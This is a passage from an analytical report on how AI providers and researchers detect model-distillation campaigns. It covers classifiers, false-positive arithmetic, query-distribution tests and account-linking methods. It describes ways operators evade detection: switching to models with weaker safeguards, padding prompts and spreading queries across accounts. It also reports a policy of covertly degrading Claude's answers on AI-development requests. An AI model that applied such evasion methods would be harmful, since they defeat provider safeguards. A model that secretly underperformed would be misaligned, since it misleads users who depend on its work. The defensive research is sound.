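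Operators can also switch to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that Zhipu gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, because its staff judged their safeguards to be weaker. The report attributes the switch to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, not to the distillation classifier, but an operator blocked by a good distillation classifier could also switch models. KultureGeek reports that in October the two-stage classifier covered Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. That list does not include Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the models from which Alibaba had taken its reasoning traces.

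The fall can't be attributed to the classifier alone, because over the same months Anthropic also introduced limits on moving reasoning between conversations and accounts, and was banning accounts faster. The figure also leaves out everything a student model can learn without the trace. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study of how cybersecurity skills transfer to a student model. The study uses final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions as its baseline, since any customer can collect those.

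The classifier's reported false-positive rate is below 0.1%. The press reports don't say whether this is a share of requests or of accounts, or how Anthropic established which cases were legitimate. The rate also depends heavily on which traffic is counted. Suppose 1% of legitimate requests, such as some from tutors and auditors, resemble elicitation, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of those and nothing else. Its false-positive rate would be 5% for these requests but 0.05% across all legitimate requests, which is below the reported limit.

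None of the press reports gives the system's recall, the share of real extraction it catches. Reuters quotes Anthropic's claim that the system is "roughly as robust" as the safeguards that keep Claude from helping to build bioweapons, but that comparison doesn't measure recall. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic had internal and external teams attack the filters and then fixed the weaknesses they found. This is a sensible way to improve a classifier, but real operators may use other methods and make many more attempts than the testers did. Anthropic accepts that the new system has not yet faced an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt, and it doesn't know how long the defences will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

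### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI also combines classifiers with model training, restrictions in the API and investigations of coordinated activity. In an internal test that OpenAI reported, an adaptive automated attacker tried to recover reasoning that the model had produced for an earlier prompt. The average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones.

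The 0.2% success rate is more informative than a fall in observed extraction, because OpenAI knew about every attempt and could count the ones that succeeded. But the model and its safeguards changed together, so the test can't show how much the classifiers contributed. The test also concerns the recovery of protected reasoning from an earlier turn, so the rate doesn't show how well OpenAI detects customers who harvest fully worked solutions, which they can request in the visible reply without recovering anything. The measurement also excludes honest requests.

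Google has disclosed less. Its February account of the campaign against Gemini gives neither a false-positive rate nor recall. Google DeepMind's work on two-stage probes shows that the company has the technology for such a classifier, but not that those probes detected the campaign.

### From flagged requests to flagged accounts

Rarity lowers precision for requests just as it does for accounts. If 1,000 of a million requests are extractions, a classifier with 90% recall (an invented figure) and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would catch 900 of them. It would also wrongly flag 999 of the 999,000 legitimate requests, so more than half of its flags would be mistakes.

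About 90% of the flags would be correct if extractions were ten times as common, but only about 8% would be if they were a tenth as common. So if a classifier drives most distillers away, a smaller share of its flags will be correct, even though its error rates haven't changed. If the provider keeps banning people at the same threshold, a growing proportion of those it bans will be innocent.

The example also shows why recall is so hard to measure on live traffic. The classifier misses 100 extractions among about 998,000 unflagged requests. An investigator who read 10,000 of those requests at random would come across one extraction on average, and might well not recognise it.

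One remedy for the false flags is to wait for several of them before acting against an account. Consider an honest account that sends 100 requests, each with a 0.1% chance of a wrong flag. If the errors are independent, the chance of three or more flags is

1 − [0.999¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹ + 4,950 × 0.001² × 0.999⁹⁸] ≈ 0.00015

where the terms in brackets are the chances of no flags, one flag and two flags. That is about one honest account in 6,600. If the million requests came from 10,000 accounts with 100 requests each, the rule would wrongly flag one or two accounts. It would almost certainly catch an account that sent 100 extractions. If an operator spread the 1,000 extractions over 500 accounts, however, no account could reach three flags through its two extractions alone, and the provider would have to count flags over the linked pool.

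The assumption of independence fails for the tutoring product, because its software puts the same instruction into every request, telling the model to show each step in full. A classifier that wrongly flags one of these requests will probably flag most of the others for the same reason. Ten such products with 100 requests each could account for the entire 0.1% error rate in the example, with no false flags on the other honest accounts. The three-flag rule would then catch ten innocent companies instead of one or two. Raising the threshold to ten flags would make wrongful action practically impossible if errors were independent, but here it would still catch all ten.

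A fixed limit on flags works poorly for customers who send many requests. A company that sends 10,000 legitimate requests a day would collect about ten false flags daily, even if the errors were independent. A provider can instead use the proportion of requests flagged, and count repeated flags on one template as one. It will still need a person to review the product before cutting off its access.

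### Blocking, bans and charges

Anthropic says it blocks requests and bans the associated accounts when it is confident that a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign or other unauthorised use. The word "set" implies that one flag isn't enough for a ban. The company also prefers to identify the organisation behind a group of proxy accounts before it acts, so that it can remove them together.

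It has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. Clubic and KultureGeek report that the bans sometimes came less than two hours after a campaign began, but this doesn't establish how long a typical campaign lasts. At the peak rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba, an operator would complete nearly 250,000 exchanges in two hours. When Anthropic banned the first of Alibaba's two account pools, the traffic quickly moved to the second.

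Anthropic also uses measures short of a ban. It caps usage, and it can demand proof of identity when an account shows signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country. Accounts that fail the check lose access. The check makes each false identity more expensive to maintain, but it also shuts out honest people who can't or won't supply the documents.

Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some requests that it blocks before the model answers. According to KultureGeek, this applies where the company estimates the filter's error rate at below 0.1%. When blocked attempts are free, an operator can make as many as the accounts allow and pay only for the successes. With a charge for every attempt, an operator who succeeds once in 500 tries pays for 500 requests to get each trace. But proxies also use stolen keys, and the company whose key was stolen is then presumably billed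 for the blocked requests. An honest customer whose template confuses the classifier may also pay for many requests that produced nothing.

Anthropic also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and this lost revenue gives it a commercial reason not to flag customers carelessly. It has less of an incentive to be careful with a small tutoring company than with a large account, since the small company's business is worth less to Anthropic than access to Claude is to the company.

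### Preserved thinking

Another safeguard, which Anthropic calls preserved thinking, applies whether or not anyone has been flagged. When a customer's software sends earlier reasoning back to the API, the server checks that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the available tools and all the earlier messages have not changed since the model produced that reasoning. If any of them have changed, the API returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, drops the reasoning and lets the model continue without it.

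Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* explains that the check exists because a user who changed the conversation around the encrypted reasoning could get Claude to decrypt and print it. The check compares the old context with the new one without judging the user's purpose, so it does not affect a tutor who leaves the conversation unchanged, however closely the tutor's requests resemble elicitation.

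The consistency check affects developers who edit conversations for good reasons. Long-running agents often save space by replacing old messages with a summary, which is called compaction, and Anthropic thinks this is probably the most common reason that customers have to change their software. Others insert reminders partway through a task or change the list of tools. The check stops every customer whose software makes such an edit until they adapt it, whereas a statistical classifier would wrongly stop only a few. Anthropic now offers its own compaction and a way to change tools without rewriting earlier turns, both in beta. Customers can also keep an application running by dropping the reasoning, but the model may then write many more tokens, which they pay for.

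Anthropic introduced the check in steps. On Fable 5.1 and the three 5.5 models, it applies only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026, because the company saw the most distillation-related abuse from new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to everyone.

Related rules limit where reasoning can be used. According to the developer documentation, also called *Preserved thinking*, older models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones, which stops an operator from taking a trace to a model with weaker protection. If a model refuses a request and another takes over, the replacement works without the first model's reasoning. On many recent models, the API can also leave out reasoning that came from another account if that account is no longer in good standing. An operator who has saved thousands of thinking signatures can therefore lose the use of them when Anthropic bans the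 accounts that produced them. Honest customers are usually little affected, since the request still succeeds and accounts in the same parent organisation are linked automatically.

### Altering answers without telling the customer

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI also proposes subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers instead of blocking them. Operators know at once that an attempt has failed if they are blocked, but they may train on a slightly worse answer without noticing the change.

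In June 2026, Anthropic announced a similar measure for requests that appeared to concern the development of frontier language models. Claude Fable 5's safeguards would make the model less effective on these requests without notifying the user. Willison (2026) quotes the company's list of methods: changing the prompt, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activations) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It contrasted this with its response to distillation attempts, which remained visible to the user.

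Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the announcement "appalling" and that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, found it "shockingly hostile". Critics feared that the restrictions, and especially the secrecy, would obstruct academic research.

The objection to secrecy is especially strong for distillation. In the example with a million requests, more than half of the altered answers would go to honest customers. A company that receives an error message can complain or use another model, but one that receives a subtly wrong answer may pass it on to a student or build it into a product. Customers who don't know they were flagged also can't report the mistake, and those reports are one of the few ways a provider can discover that its classifier is wrongly flagging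 a whole class of products. Altering answers might be defensible for a pool that investigators have already tied to a laboratory, but it is a bad response to a classifier's score alone, particularly if a proxy is mixing the laboratory's requests with those of ordinary users.

### Customers flagged by mistake

Anthropic doesn't publish a count of customers wrongly banned for distillation, and the nearest figures cover all its bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned decisions between July and December 2025. Assuming one appeal per account, about 3.6% of the banned accounts appealed, and about 3.3% of the appeals succeeded.

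Overturned bans thus amount to about 0.12% of the total. This does not indicate the classifier's false-positive rate, although the two numbers are close. The false-positive rate is a share of legitimate cases, while this is a share of bans, most of which may be for fraud, spam or other violations. The ban figures also end nine months before Anthropic described the new classifier's results, and they don't include customers who had requests blocked but kept their accounts.

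Even as a measure of wrongful bans in general, 1,700 is probably too low, because some innocent people don't appeal and reviewers sometimes reject good appeals. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as appealed bans were overturned, there would have been about 47,000 wrongful bans. That estimate could easily be too high, because an operator with thousands of fake accounts has little reason to contest the loss of one, so the accounts that never appealed probably include a larger share of fraud. Anthropic could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed and reporting distillation cases separately.

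## Experiments with detectors that read the queries

Academic researchers describe their detectors in much more detail than providers describe theirs, and their experiments give some idea of how much a provider could learn from the text of queries alone. Most of these detectors compare the overall pattern of a batch of queries with that of ordinary traffic, rather than judging each query separately.

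### Monitors for single accounts

The early detectors protected image classifiers, models that take a picture and return a label such as "stop sign". An attacker who wanted to copy a classifier typically started with a few real pictures, made many slightly altered versions of them, and recorded the label the classifier returned for each. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) describes a monitor that detects this kind of copying from the regularity of the alterations.

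For each new picture, PRADA finds the closest earlier picture from the same account that received the same label, and records the distance between the two. An honest customer's distances should roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). An attacker who alters pictures in steps of a fixed size repeatedly produces the same few distances. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it removes the outliers and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W, which runs from 0 to 1 and is close to 1 when the values fit a normal distribution. It raises an alarm if W is below a threshold δ, which the provider chooses for each model.

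On a model that recognised handwritten digits, a δ of 0.96 gave no false alarms in simulated honest traffic. PRADA caught two attacks after 120 and 130 queries, soon after the attackers had used up their 100 real pictures. On a model that recognised road signs, a δ of 0.87 avoided false alarms but missed one attack entirely. Raising it to 0.94 caught that attack but set off many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached.

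*SEAT* (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) counts the pairs of near-copies among each account's queries and cancels the account if there are too many. It finds them with an encoder, a neural network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, trained to give similar numbers to a picture and an altered version of it. On 13 sets of honest picture queries, its false-positive rate was below 0.05%. Attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts, a substantial expense that a large proxy service might well be able to afford.

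Both monitors rely on attackers sending queries with an artificial structure. *ES Attack* (2020) generated its pictures from scratch, and PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 it checked. *D-ADD* (2025) found only a subtle difference in W between honest and malicious queries. Someone distilling a language model has even less need for near-copies, since public collections contain hundreds of thousands of different problems, but honest customers send many near-copies because their software uses templates. PRADA's comparison of pictures with the same label also has no obvious equivalent for language models, which don't sort their inputs into classes.

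In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) found that the older methods transfer poorly. Applied to text without modification, PRADA flagged 51.6% of legitimate query streams and 49.0% of the attackers'. SEAT flagged 14.3% of legitimate accounts and 15.0% of attacking ones. Because each method flagged both groups at similar rates, an alarm from either was useless as evidence of extraction.

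Liu and colleagues adapted SEAT to text and had it flag batches with unusually few similar pairs as well as those with unusually many. Its average detection rate rose from 33.9% to 78.2%, but its false positive rate also rose, from 7.0% to 13.0%. Some of the extraction traffic must have been more varied than the legitimate traffic, though SEAT's designers had assumed the opposite for pictures.

A few early researchers also considered attackers with several accounts. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) described a monitor that estimated how much of a model several users could recover by combining their queries. *FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) identified colluding accounts by similarities in how their queries differed from the model's training data. These methods also came from work on conventional classifiers.

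### Comparing a window of traffic with legitimate traffic

Liu and colleagues' own detector examines a traffic window, a batch of queries (1,500 by default) from one account, several accounts or the whole API over a short period. A sentence encoder converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then measures how far the window's embeddings, taken together, differ from those of past legitimate traffic.

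The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For a window T and a reference batch R of legitimate queries, its squared value is

MMD² = (mean similarity of pairs within R) + (mean similarity of pairs within T) − 2 × (mean similarity of pairs with one query from each)

The similarity of two queries at distance d is e^(−d²/2h²), where h sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Liu and colleagues average the results for four values of h. If T and R come from the same kind of traffic, the three means are about equal and MMD² is close to zero. If T has a different mix of subjects, queries resemble their own batch more than the other batch, and MMD² rises.

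For example, suppose each embedding is a single number, h is 1, the reference batch has queries at positions 0, 1 and 2, and the window has queries at 2, 3 and 3. Queries at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 then have similarities of 1, 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01.

- Within the reference batch, the mean is (0.61 + 0.61 + 0.14) / 3 = 0.45.
- Within the window, it is (0.61 + 0.61 + 1) / 3 = 0.74.
- Across the nine mixed pairs, it is 3.27 / 9 = 0.36.

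So MMD² = 0.45 + 0.74 − 2 × 0.36 = 0.47. The real detector repeats the comparison with 20 reference batches and averages the results. This example assumes an average of 0.44.

The detector compares 1,000 pairs of legitimate batches and uses the 95th percentile of their scores as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.30, the detector flags the example window. The provider needs no examples of attacks, which helps considerably when operators keep changing their prompts.

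A 95th-percentile threshold should flag about 5% of legitimate windows, but it flagged only 0.3%. This is probably because the threshold comes from single comparisons, while a window's score is an average of 20 and so varies less. With only one comparison per window, the false-positive rate was 5.3%. The mismatch reduces false positives here, but it means a provider can't infer the actual error rate from the percentile it chose.

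Liu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of attack and legitimate traffic, built from four published extraction attacks. One attack generates medical questions, and the legitimate queries for it were medical questions from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Another puts reading-comprehension questions from the SQuAD collection into a fixed template, and the legitimate queries were the same kind of question without the template. The other two draw their queries from Wikipedia text and target models that do tasks such as classifying film reviews or news stories, and the legitimate queries came from the datasets for those tasks.

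All the detectors in the comparison used the same embeddings and had thresholds set using only legitimate queries. Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far a point lies from the centre of a dataset, was the closest competitor.

| Detector | Legitimate windows flagged | Attack windows flagged: 5% attack queries | 10% attack queries | 25% attack queries | All attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
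| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

MMD catches more attacks than the adapted SEAT and PRADA, with far fewer false positives. Mahalanobis distance catches more of the windows with 5% attack queries than MMD does, but it flags one legitimate window in seven. A fairer comparison would set every detector to the same false-positive rate before measuring detection.

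The sharp drop at 5% follows from the formula. If a share ρ of the window comes from the attacker, the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for pure attack traffic, so at 5% only 1/400 of the signal remains. Larger windows help because the random variation in MMD² shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of queries. Halving the smallest detectable share therefore takes a window about four times as large. In tests on five of the combinations, the detection rate at a 5% share rose from 1.2% with windows of 100 queries to 74.4% with windows of 1,500.

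Detection rates also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. At 5%, the detector caught every window of the templated SQuAD attack, but only 4% of windows when the attacker hid Wikipedia sentences among SQuAD questions, which are also about Wikipedia articles. The detection rate for an operator whose prompts resemble a provider's ordinary traffic would be closer to 4%.

Window size matters for the real campaigns too. An account that sends six requests a day, like the average one in Moonshot's relay, would take 250 days to fill a window of 1,500. The provider would have to combine accounts, but it can't choose the right ones until it has linked them. If it drew windows from all its API traffic instead, the relay's 30,000 requests a day would make up at least 5% of that traffic only if the provider handled no more than 600,000 requests a day.

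The 0.3% false-positive rate is also probably optimistic, because Liu and colleagues split each legitimate dataset at random into a reference part and a test part. The two parts differ only by chance, whereas real traffic changes from week to week. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran an MMD test on successive weeks of real chat. The test produced 11.6% false alarms at a threshold intended to give 1%. It caught 60% of campaigns that used generated mathematics problems and 1% of those that used a broad mix of generated instructions.

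A provider that trains a detector on past traffic also has to know that the traffic was legitimate. When Liu and colleagues mixed 1% attack queries into the reference data, detection of windows with 5% attack queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 5% in the reference data, the detector flagged 62.7% of legitimate windows, because clean traffic now looked unusual. An extraction campaign that goes undiscovered for months could contaminate a provider's reference data in the same way, even if the campaign's operator didn't plan it.

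### Finding the accounts behind a shift in topic

A provider that flags a window of traffic from the whole API learns that something unusual is going on, but not which accounts are responsible. Khilar, an independent researcher, tested ways to identify those accounts, using about a million messages from WildChat and treating each anonymised network address as an account. Each simulated campaign had 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or roughly 33 each. That matched the volume of ordinary accounts, and monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost none of the campaigns.

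The test summarises the subjects that each account asked about during a week and compares them with the traffic of the preceding four weeks. It then finds accounts that depart from the norm in a similar direction, for instance towards mathematics. Mathematically, it builds a matrix of the similarities between accounts and takes its leading eigenvector, which gives each account a weight according to its part in the strongest shared pattern. The fewest accounts that together carry half of this weight become the suspected group. The group's score is

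log(concentration at a coarse scale) − log(concentration at a fine scale)

where concentration means how tightly the queries cluster compared with independent ones. The coarse scale picks up a shared topic and the fine scale picks up near-copies.

If a group is 60 times as concentrated as independent queries on the coarse scale and twice as concentrated on the fine scale, its score is log 60 − log 2 = 3.4, using natural logarithms. A company whose software sends almost the same request from every account might have values of 60 and 40, which give a score of only 0.4. The subtraction keeps many legitimate templates below the alarm threshold, but it also discards the evidence from near-copies that SEAT relied on.

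Khilar set the threshold from the scores of whole past weeks. Shuffling accounts from different weeks would give more data but remove the coordination among honest users, such as students asking about the same homework before a deadline. A campaign has to stand out from the most distinctive of these honest groups, not just from the average user.

On 24 test weeks, the test caught 93% of campaigns that used MetaMathQA, a public collection of generated mathematics problems, and 62% of those that used generated programming tasks. It caught only about 1% of campaigns with broad generated instructions or random real prompts. Its false-alarm rate was 0.7%.

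When the test did raise an alarm, it named 12–31% of the campaign's accounts with a precision of 0.94 to 1.00, so almost none of the accounts it named were innocent. In a campaign of 50 accounts, it would name about 6 to 15. Recall was low partly because the test is designed to name only the accounts with the most weight. An investigator could use the named accounts as seeds for the methods in Khilar's *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), which link accounts by the timing of requests.

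Precision was high largely because the campaigns were large, making up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each window. A campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 would make up 0.05%. Khilar also assembled larger populations from the whole year's data, and in these, detection fell from 100% to zero as the campaign's share of accounts fell from 20% to 0.5%. The true campaign accounts still scored above the threshold as a group, but the test had selected other accounts. Khilar found no version of the test that was both sensitive and properly calibrated when the campaign made up 2.5% of accounts or less.

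Queries were much more useful once some of the accounts were known. Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts, added the accounts whose queries departed from the norm in the direction most similar to theirs, and recovered between 96% and 100% of the campaign in populations of up to 10,000. Khilar gave the method the campaign's size and fitted the threshold to the test data, so a provider should expect to do worse. The result is still a good reason to use payment records or metadata to find the first few accounts, and then queries to find more.

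The test can't reliably distinguish extraction from honest benchmarking. Khilar also simulated honest customers who ran GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, from 3 or 10 accounts. These customers set off the alarm in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as a distillation campaign did. A company comparing several models before choosing one might produce the same traffic.

Khilar proves that no test based on queries can avoid this problem completely. Let π be the chance that, in a given week, a group of honest accounts sends queries with exactly the same statistical pattern as a campaign's, independently of everyone else. A test with a false-alarm rate of α can catch the campaign with probability at most α/π, because it can't distinguish the two groups. If customers run such a benchmark one week in ten, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate will catch a matching campaign in at most 10%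 of weeks. The much higher detection rates in the experiments were possible because matching groups were rare in the chat logs. Such groups may be much more common among developers who use an API.

### What less conspicuous prompts cost

An operator could avoid attention by sending queries that look more like everyone else's, but those queries may teach a student model less. To measure this trade-off, Khilar trained a small, 360-million-parameter student on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from each of four kinds of campaign. The student solved 3.5% of GSM8K problems before training. The table shows its gain in percentage points and how often Khilar's most robust detector caught each kind of campaign.

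| Kind of campaign | Prompts | Gain on GSM8K | Weeks in which the detector caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Problems from MetaMathQA | 10.4 | 100% |
| Half padding | The same problems mixed equally with real users' prompts | 7.6 | 50–57% |
| Written | Problems that a model reworded in users' style | 4.4 | None above the false-alarm level |
| Tilted | Real users' prompts, selected so that half concern mathematics | 2.2 | 4% |

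The written campaign was tested on the weeks Khilar had used to develop the detectors. The other detection rates are more trustworthy than the earlier results because they come from 17 later weeks, on which Khilar ran the finished detectors unchanged. The false-alarm rate of 1.9% was still fairly close to the intended 1%.

The detector in the table improves on the content test by using only the direction in which each account departs from the norm and ignoring the distance. An account that mixes mathematics with ordinary chat departs less than one that sends only mathematics, but still in the direction of mathematics. On the later weeks, the original test caught none of the padded campaigns, while the improved test, with a different encoder, caught 89% of them.

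The student gained 27% less from the padded campaign than from the dataset campaign, but padding would deter an operator less than that figure suggests. The student learned about as much from a padded campaign as from an unpadded one half the size, so the ordinary prompts just used up half the queries. An operator with enough money and accounts could make up the difference by sending more queries, which looks affordable at the volumes Anthropic reported for Alibaba.

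A shortage of suitable prompts limited the other two campaigns. Khilar's pool of real messages contained only 2,933 on mathematics, and raising the tilted campaign to 10,000 queries brought no further gain. For the written campaign, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reworded 5,000 problems, but a classifier accepted only 395 as resembling real users' messages. After further selection to match real prompts, the campaign had about as much variety as 151 distinct problems. A laboratory in 2026 has far better models for writing prompts. A laboratory that relays its own customers' requests doesn't need to imitate users, and Khilar did not simulate a relay.

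The small gains are also imprecise. The GSM8K test used 400 problems, so 2.2 points is about 9 problems and 4.4 points about 18, averaged over two training runs. The difference is too small to establish that written prompts are better than tilted ones. The dataset campaign gained about 42 problems, and its lead over either of them is much harder to attribute to chance. But it had an advantage on this test because MetaMathQA consists partly of reworded GSM8K training questions.

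The trade-off disappeared when the student already had the skill. A different model, with 500 million parameters, gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics prompts and 8.6 from 900. Neither padding half the prompts nor choosing natural-looking problems made a measurable difference. The examples probably taught the model little more than how to present an answer. Whether Qwen and Kimi resemble this student or the earlier one depends on the task. They have no trouble with grade-school mathematics, but they may still lack some of the agentic skills that their developers are accused of extracting from Claude.

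Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off on film reviews, which the student had to classify as positive or negative. When the attacker selected queries partly for their resemblance to legitimate ones, detection in windows with 5% attack queries fell from 84% to 70%, but the student's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the student lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. In windows with at least 10% attack queries, detection stayed at 100%. The experiment covered only one task and two ways of selecting queries, and Liu and colleagues accept that a more determined attacker could do better.

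### Simulated campaigns and public data

Researchers who build an attack themselves know exactly which accounts belong to it, which a provider never does. But the simulated attack can contain patterns that a real campaign wouldn't have. Khilar filled the campaign accounts with prompts drawn from a shared pool, so each account covered a wider range of subjects than a real person would. Even when every prompt came from a real user, the improved detector ranked these simulated groups above legitimate ones with an AUC of 0.88. Some of the detector's apparent success at recognising inconspicuous campaigns may therefore come from the way Khilar assembled the accounts.

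Real campaigns can be easier to spot as well. Khilar's test caught 94% of campaigns that wrapped MetaMathQA problems in a fixed template, comparable to Alibaba's fixed instruction. A provider that knew the template's wording could find it with a simple text search. None of the experiments measures how much a statistical test would add to such a search.

The legitimate traffic is a bigger concern, because WildChat contains people's conversations with a chatbot, while much of an API's traffic comes from software that runs the same task thousands of times. Many people can also share one network address, and one person can use several. Even within WildChat, the coordination among honest accounts varied over time. Khilar compared the strongest shared pattern among real accounts with the strongest after shuffling their queries, and the ratio rose from 1.14 in the earlier period to 2.22 in the later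 one. A threshold that works on one period of chat may therefore fail on the next, and nobody outside the providers knows the ratio for an API.

Liu and colleagues use even narrower legitimate traffic, which most of their 14 tests represent with a single dataset, such as film reviews or news stories. A provider's customers collectively ask about all of these subjects, so extraction queries on any one of them would stand out less than in these tests.

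These experiments include almost no attempts to elicit reasoning. The four attacks that Liu and colleagues used collect labels, answers or domain knowledge, and none was designed to recover a hidden trace. Khilar's MetaMathQA campaigns come closer because the student trains on worked solutions, but those solutions came with the dataset, so no model had to reveal or reconstruct its reasoning to supply them.

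The sentence encoders may also be poorly suited to the task. They mainly capture what a query is about, and a mathematics problem has the same subject whether the customer wants the answer, a worked solution or the model's hidden trace. A more direct experiment would give the same problems to simulated tutors, auditors and distillers and vary only what they ask the model to reveal. It would also need to include the model's responses, which neither Liu and colleagues' detector nor Khilar's content tests examine.

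## Field studies of linking accounts by shared attributes and joint behaviour

Providers mention behavioural fingerprinting, which looks for habits that recur across one operator's accounts, and tools that identify coordinated activity. As Khilar points out, they don't explain how either works. Social networks have dealt with coordinated accounts for much longer, and researchers working with Facebook have described two of its systems in enough detail to show what a model provider could borrow.

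### How SynchroTrap finds accounts that act together

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which looked for fake and hijacked accounts on Facebook and Instagram. It exploits the fact that an operator who, for example, sells thousands of followers by a deadline has limited time and machines, so the accounts tend to act on the same targets, or from the same network addresses, at about the same time.

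The system records each action as an account, a time and an object that the operator can't easily avoid reusing. For logins and photo uploads, the object is the network address. For the other actions, the object is the target, such as the Page that an account Likes or the Instagram user it follows. Actions by two accounts match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, for instance an hour.

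SynchroTrap then compares the two accounts over a longer period, such as a week, using the Jaccard similarity:

J = (number of shared items) / (number of distinct items in total)

Each pair of matching actions counts as one shared item. If one account performs 10 actions, another performs 12, and 8 actions from each match, their Jaccard similarity is J = 8 / (10 + 12 − 8) = 0.57. The system compares only accounts that have an object in common, so it skips most of the billions of possible pairs.

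Next, the system links every pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold. It then uses single-linkage clustering, which means that if A is linked to B and B to C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and C have little in common. Finally, it discards small clusters. Facebook's security team set the minimum at 200 accounts because almost all the accounts in clusters above that size turned out to be malicious.

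In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than 2 million accounts. Facebook's specialists inspected random samples and confirmed at least 99% of the sampled accounts for each of the five kinds of action. For the three kinds that Facebook was already policing, Facebook's other systems had missed at least 70% of the accounts SynchroTrap found. Nobody knows how many accounts SynchroTrap missed. Cao and colleagues had to keep its thresholds confidential.

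The minimum cluster size probably explains much of the high precision. Hundreds of unrelated people rarely upload photos at the same times for a week, but an honest company may well spread one job over hundreds of API keys. Khilar included a legitimate company's keys in the timing experiments because they look exactly like a campaign. A large cluster on an API is therefore much weaker evidence of wrongdoing than one on Facebook.

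### What CopyCatch and BotMiner add

An earlier Facebook system, *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013), looked only for purchased Likes. It defined a suspicious group as at least n accounts that all Liked the same m Pages, with the Likes for each Page falling within one time window. Facebook's staff investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters and found that all came from deceptive Likes.

CopyCatch also limits what a group can do without detection, however many accounts it has. Beutel and colleagues illustrate this with n = 20, m = 5 and a window of one week. Suppose a seller has N = 1,000 accounts and M = 100 Pages to promote, and adds as many Likes as possible to each Page in turn. All the accounts can Like the first four Pages, but only 19 can Like each of the others. The total is

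(m − 1)N + (n − 1)M − (n − 1)(m − 1) = 4,000 + 1,900 − 76 = 5,824

out of a possible 100,000. After that, each Page can gain fewer than 20 Likes a week. A cleverer seller might do better, since finding the best strategy is an unsolved mathematical problem.

This limit doesn't apply to distillation. A seller of Likes needs many accounts to act on the same Page, but a distiller can divide a list of problems so that no two accounts send the same one. The distiller's accounts don't need to act at the same moment either, and Khilar finds that a fixed set of workers uses its keys in turn. A provider therefore has to look for what an operator does reuse, such as cards, addresses, software and standing instructions.

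*BotMiner*, by Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, looks for botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers under one operator's control. It groups computers by the pattern of their network traffic and, separately, by suspicious activity such as sending spam or scanning other machines. A computer gets a high score if the groups it belongs to overlap, with the overlap again measured by Jaccard similarity.

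Gu and colleagues tested BotMiner by mixing recordings of eight botnets into traffic from a university network. It found every bot in six of the botnets and all but one in each of the other two. On ten days of ordinary traffic, it wrongly flagged at most about 1% of the computers per day. One part of the test was generous, because the recording of the largest botnet contained only command traffic and Gu and colleagues assumed that their monitor would have detected its scanning.

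A model provider could use the same idea to check clusters of linked accounts against the flags from a classifier for reasoning elicitation. If 300 accounts share a university's network address and the classifier flags 6 of them, many students probably use that address. If 300 accounts share a few payment cards and the classifier flags 240, the two kinds of evidence support each other. This check could still miss a relay's genuine tasks.

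### A graph of API accounts

A model API provider can apply these methods by listing each account's payment cards, network addresses, client software and prompt templates. It can then calculate the similarity between accounts, link pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold and examine the resulting clusters, as SynchroTrap does.

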